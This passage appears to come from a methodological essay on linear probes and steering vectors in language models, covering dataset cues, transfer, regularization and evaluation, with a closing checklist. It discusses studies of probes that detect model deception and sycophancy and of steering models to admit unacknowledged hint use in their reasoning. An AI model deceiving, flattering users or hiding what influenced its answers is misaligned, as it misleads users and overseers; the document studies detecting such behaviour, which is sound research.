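With 1,000 pairs per sample, the directions estimated from two samples are almost identical, yet steering moves the activation 0.75 units toward the list format for every unit toward honesty. The list-format cue also makes the direction look more stable, because it lengthens the mean without adding noise. Without the cue, the cosine between samples of 100 pairs would be only 0.77. The cue counts as signal in split-half cosines, sign flips and held-out accuracy on the same kind of data.

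Testing on data without the cue can reveal the cue's influence on the direction. On answers that contain no lists, the distance between the class means along the estimated direction falls from 1.25 to 0.80. If only the dishonest answers contain lists, it falls to 0.35. If the cue's vector were longer than the concept's, the direction would rank the examples in this last case in the wrong order.

A researcher who knows about the cue can balance it. If the list is on the honest side in a share s of the pairs and on the dishonest side in the rest, the mean contains 2s − 1 times the cue vector. With s = 0.75, the cosine with honesty is at most 0.94. With s = 0.5, the cue vector cancels and the cosine can get arbitrarily close to 1 with enough pairs. Balancing thus removes a bias that a larger sample would not. It also adds a little noise, which raises the total variance from 30 to about 30.6,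 so the same accuracy takes about 2% more pairs.

Some cues are harder to balance because they are almost part of the label. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio use, a professor might claim that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply agrees, and the candid reply says it is in Kyrgyzstan. In 29% of the candid examples, the reply agrees with a true claim, which is meant to stop a probe from just detecting agreement. But all the sycophantic replies agree with the user, so the difference of means still contains about 71% of whatever agreement adds to the activation. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

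The label is also perfectly confounded with truth in the same data, since every sycophantic reply is false and every candid reply is true. The direction may therefore represent falsehood as much as deference to the user. Adding replies that are false but contradict the user, such as "Bishkek is in France", would help separate the two.

### How well directions transfer

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes show how much a result can depend on the test data. In each training pair, the same partial statement of fact follows two different system prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. On held-out pairs, the difference of means, averaged over the statement's tokens, had an AUROC of 1.000. It scored 0.992 on AI Liar, a small dataset where the replies are also identical and only the system prompt differs, but 0.654 on Roleplaying, where the replies themselves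 contain the lies. Logistic regression scored 1.000, 0.974 and 0.706 on the same three test sets. Without Roleplaying, both directions would have seemed to detect deception almost perfectly.

Such a drop could come from a change of topic, writing style or question format, or from how the wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these causes in four language models. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite every question and answer in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial). They then trained logistic regression on 400 of the textbook-style questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

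| Test data | Mean AUROC, or change in it |
|---|---|
| New questions in textbook style | 0.775 |
| New medical specialties | −0.03 |
| The other three styles | −0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, a different exam set | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

Medical specialty barely affected the probe's performance, but the probe scored close to chance on MedMCQA. Mishra and colleagues then rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as MedQA-style case descriptions and left the answers unchanged. The AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original questions, so question format doesn't explain the drop. They conclude by elimination that the cause is how the exam writers constructed the items, most plausibly the wrong answers.

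Answer length may be part of the explanation. The language model tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, so word count alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 in the rewritten data, but only 0.52 in the original MedMCQA data. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested the probe on MedQA's original answers, where word count also had an AUROC of 0.52, the probe's AUROC was 0.653. That is 0.12 lower than with the rewritten answers on the same exam, and this difference matches the entire drop on MMLU-medical.

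Mishra and colleagues correctly point out that an AUROC of 0.653 is above chance, so the probe detects something besides length. They also say that none of their comparisons depends on the length cue. That is doubtful for the transfer to MedMCQA, because the training answers contained the cue and the test answers didn't. When they had the language model rewrite the MedMCQA answers too, the AUROC rose to 0.727. Rewriting changes more than length, so we don't know how much of the rise came from the length cue. Training a probe on the original MedQA answers and testing it on the original MedMCQA answers would give a fairer estimate of the drop between exams.

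The same experiments suggest that more varied data can help where more data of the same kind would not. A probe trained on the same 400 questions, but with equal shares of the four styles, gained an average of 0.061 AUROC on the three non-textbook styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook style.

### Does the L2 penalty explain the failure on clinical notes?

Clinical notes, which consist of fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest style for every model. The difference of means outperformed logistic regression on them by an average of 0.070 AUROC. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the L2 penalty makes logistic regression rely too heavily on the textbook training data, whereas the difference of means has no penalty.

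This explanation gets the effect of the penalty backwards. Without coordinate-by-coordinate rescaling, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means as λ grows. If the penalty were the problem, the difference of means should do worst on clinical notes, but it does best.

A penalty that is too weak would explain the results better. Mishra and colleagues used scikit-learn's C = 1 with 800 training statements, so λ is about 0.001. The models have 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can almost certainly separate the training data perfectly. In some combinations of model and style, nearly all of the probe's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which is typical of a weak penalty.

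The probe may then have lost accuracy on clinical notes because it fitted noise in the 800 statements, or because it adapted to the pattern of variance in textbook prose, which clinical notes don't share. Logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the difference of means on textbook style (0.776 against 0.754), which suggests that some of its adjustment fitted a real pattern specific to that style.

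Refitting the probe with C lowered in steps from 1 to, say, one millionth would test both explanations. If Mishra and colleagues are right, AUROC on clinical notes should fall as the penalty gets stronger. If the penalty was too weak, AUROC should rise toward that of the difference of means. The researcher should choose the final C on data that includes more than one style, because textbook data alone would probably favour a weak penalty again.

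### Cosines between datasets

Comparing directions from different datasets can reveal a cue that differs between them. Suppose two datasets share the concept from the honesty example, but each has its own cue of length 0.75, at a right angle to the concept and to the other cue. With unlimited data, each direction has a cosine of 0.80 with the concept, and the two have a cosine of 0.64 with each other. Their average has a cosine of 0.88 with the concept, and the average over four such datasets would reach 0.94. Independent cues therefore average out over datasets as noise does over pairs. If the datasets share a cue, their directions agree more closely than the concept alone would make them, and averaging does not remove the cue.

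Real comparisons are harder to interpret. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit to using hints. They took questions from three benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), and added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models sometimes mention the hint in the reasoning they write before answering. The steering vector is the difference of means between reasoning that mentions the hint and reasoning that doesn't.

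In Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78. A vector from all three datasets pooled had cosines of 0.91 with the GPQA vector and 0.72 with the MMLU vector, but these comparisons are not independent, because the pooled vector uses the same examples. The BBH vector had cosines of only 0.04 to 0.17 with the others.

The low cosines for BBH could reflect the layer as easily as the dataset, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each vector: layer 3 for BBH, 10 for MMLU, 15 for GPQA and 27 for the pooled data. They note that the vectors that matched no others, here and in a comparison between kinds of hint, all came from very early layers.

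The choice of layer was noisy. For each dataset, Nguyen and colleagues picked the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on the test set. The probes separated their training data perfectly, but the best test AUROC for this hint on GPQA was only 0.61, so a different sample might well have led to another layer. Nguyen and colleagues list both the weak selection rule and the differences in layer as limitations. Computing every vector at the same layer, and repeating the comparison at several layers, would remove the confound of differing layers. Noise in the vectors also lowers the cosines, and split-half cosines within each dataset could be used to estimate by how much.

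High cosines need to be interpreted with the same care. Nguyen and colleagues also built synthetic vectors from templates, using one set of completions that mention the hint and another that ignore it. At a common layer, the vectors for four kinds of hint had average cosines of 0.88, 0.71 and 0.88 in the three models. The models may represent mentioning a hint the same way for every kind of hint. But if the completions reuse the same phrases for every hint, that would also raise the cosines.

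### Different vectors with the same effect

A low cosine between two vectors doesn't prove that either fails to steer. Braun trained steering vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours. The vectors for one behaviour pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be easy with the others, so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the vector. Braun's convergence curves can't show these differences in direction, because each curve compares samples from a single source.

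Nguyen and colleagues found something similar across datasets and hints. When they applied a vector from one dataset to another, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the second dataset's own vector there, but only at 0.22 with the first vector's effect on its own dataset. For transfer between kinds of hint, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The higher correlations are partly inflated because both measurements use the same test questions and unsteered answers. Measuring the two effects on separate halves of the questions lowered the correlations by about as much as the smaller samples would explain.

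A linear approximation shows how two vectors with a low cosine with each other can have equal effects. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector v is proportional to g·v, where g is the gradient of the model's preference for the target behaviour with respect to the activation, so only the component of v along g matters. Two unit vectors that each have a cosine of 0.5 with g will have the same effect even if they are at a right angle to each other.

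The squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal vectors sum to at most 1, so if m orthogonal unit vectors have equal effects, each has at most 1/√m of the effect of the best unit vector. For two vectors the limit is 71%, and for 800 it is 3.5%. In 2024, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner reported finding more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made a language model write code. Under the linear approximation, each would be far less efficient than the best direction, but it can still produce the behaviour if the vector is long or if the behaviour switches on past a threshold.

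Researchers can also find steering vectors without averaging activations. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) use gradient descent on a single training example to find a vector that makes the model more likely to produce a chosen completion. Because this method optimizes the effect directly, the sample-size formula for the difference of means doesn't apply, and there is no reason to expect the vector to match the average difference between positive and negative examples. A vector that works on its one training example may depend on details of that example, so testing it on other prompts is essential.

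Nguyen and colleagues adapted this method, using about 283 target completions per setting. The optimized vectors were nearly orthogonal to the differences of means (absolute cosine at most 0.04), yet all of these vectors had similar effects when scaled to the same length. On MMLU in Gemma-3 12B, vectors from the four construction methods raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

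However, they measured these cosines on GPQA, where the effect of the difference of means was only 6 points, with a 90% interval of about ±9. Vectors with no effect would also perform alike, so the GPQA results can't show that different directions work equally well. The MMLU results are stronger evidence if the MMLU vectors were also nearly orthogonal. They didn't test a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

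Similar steering performance is therefore weak evidence that two vectors represent the same thing. It is also weak evidence that either is the concept direction, because g describes what changes this particular output, and many features of the model's state can change it.

### A steering test that any vector would pass

The 100% success rate that Gao and colleagues report for steering with *RAPTOR* directions, as measured by the probe itself, follows almost entirely from how they set the steering strength. The probe computes the score w·h + b for an activation h. Adding αv, where v = w/‖w‖, increases the score by exactly α‖w‖. To reach a target score t, Gao and colleagues use

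α = (t − w·h − b) / ‖w‖

and substituting this into the score gives t. For a target probability of 0.9999, t is 9.21. If a probe has weights of length 1.5 and the starting score is −2, α is about 7.5. A vector of random numbers would pass this test too, as long as the researcher used the same vector to set the strength and to check the result. Only a practical limit, such as rounding or a cap on α, could cause a failure.

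Activations that had already reached the target also counted as successes. Steering was necessary for only 54 to 83% of the combinations of layer and prompt, depending on the dataset and the steering direction. The steering strength α is more informative than the success rate. Its median absolute value ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, but in the most extreme case it was 249. A probe can need a very large displacement to reach its target, and the success rate doesn't measure whether the model still writes sensible text afterwards.

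Gao and colleagues compared *RAPTOR* with Gaussian Concept Subspace, which represents a concept as a distribution over directions. They generated text from 100 neutral prompts about movies, using three random seeds for each, and had a language model judge the outputs. The model was not told which method had produced them. Among the valid outputs, those from *RAPTOR* showed stronger target sentiment, with similar quality and naturalness.

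This is evidence about behaviour because the judge doesn't use the probe. But it covers only sentiment and doesn't include the difference of means. Each method also set its strength from its own probe, so one may have used longer vectors than the other. The judge removed invalid outputs before scoring the rest, so a fair comparison also needs each method's share of invalid outputs.

### Detection, self-report and behaviour

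Bajwa and Poesio compared estimators on both detection and steering. For their main steering measure, they steer the model while it reads a transcript that does not show the behaviour, then ask whether the behaviour was present, instead of using generated text. A score of 0 means no change, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, and 1 here means as large a change as replacing the transcript with one that shows the behaviour. The table gives results on data unlike the training set, with steering at twice the standard strength. The attention probe is a form of logistic regression that also learns which tokens to weight most.

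| Behaviour | AUROC: difference of means | AUROC: logistic regression | AUROC: attention probe | Steering: difference of means | Steering: logistic regression | Steering: attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Roleplaying) | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.40 | near 0 | 0.77 |

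The first two methods in the table, logistic regression and the difference of means, both average over tokens. For all three behaviours, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference of means was better at steering. Bajwa and Poesio report a reversal for sycophancy because they also include other ways of combining tokens. A difference of means from the last token alone had the best AUROC, at 0.879, and the attention probe had the largest steering score. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with last-token directions, so the best detector of sycophancy has no steering result.

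They also point out that the sycophantic and candid replies differ mostly in their final words. Averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference, while the attention probe can give those words more weight. The reversal may therefore reflect this dataset more than the estimators.

The comparison also uses vectors of different lengths. Bajwa and Poesio follow Marks and Tegmark in scaling each vector so that adding it once moves the average negative example to the positive average. For any direction other than the difference of means, this can hold only for the score along that direction, so the vector's length is the length of the difference of means multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two. A logistic-regression vector with a cosine of 0.5 would be half as long, which could explain part of its weaker effect. Bajwa and Poesio also used the difference of means to choose the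 layers, which may favour it further.

Steering changed the model's answers to questions about a transcript much more than it changed the text the model wrote. On the high-stakes data, steering with the difference of means at twice the standard strength raised the steering score by 1.34, but the judge's rating of the generated text rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 10. On Roleplaying, the same vector left the rating unchanged at 6.71.

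For sycophancy, the two measures gave opposite results. At the standard strength, the difference of means lowered the steering score by 0.92 but raised the judged sycophancy of the text from 1.04 to 9.42. Coherence fell from 8.17 to 4.17, and at twice the strength the text became incoherent. No other direction produced strongly sycophantic text at any strength, so by the judge's ratings the difference of means was the most effective at steering sycophancy too. Each rating averages one judge's scores for only 24 outputs, so small differences mean little.

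A direction can also change the behaviour that the researcher measured without changing the one that matters. Nguyen and colleagues wanted models to be open about what influenced their answers, but their labels recorded only whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. They therefore also measured the share of hinted answers that the model gave without mentioning the hint. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, steering reduced this share from 31% to 5%, while the model chose the hinted answer about as often as before. On GPQA, steering made the model mention the hint more often, but the share barely changed, from 39% to 37%. Most of the additional mentions there came when the model had not followed the hint, so the vector may encourage talking about hints more than it encourages openness.

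### A checklist

1. **Use a second dataset.** It should come from a different source, with different templates and a different format, because cues in a shared source would carry over. Check whether simple features such as word count predict the labels in either dataset. Estimate the direction at the same layer in both, correct the cosine between them for noise, and test each direction as a detector on the other dataset.

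2. **Steer at equal vector length.** Compare the difference of means, the probe and any other candidates at several common lengths, with the same layers, token positions and prompts. Include vectors from sign-flipped data at the same lengths to show what noise can do. Score the generated text with something other than the probe that supplied the direction, and count broken outputs instead of dropping them.

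3. **Steer with several resampled directions.** Split the groups into two halves ten times and steer with all 20 directions, bearing in mind that they are noisier than the final one and not independent of each other. If some directions work and others fail, the success of a single vector may be luck.

4. **Report a spread.** Give the median and range for each dataset and each measure, along with the range for the sign-flipped vectors. A median steering effect of 0.4 with a range of 0.3 to 0.5 supports a much stronger claim than the same median with a range of −0.2 to 0.9. Keep the datasets separate, because an average over them would hide a direction that works on one and fails on another.
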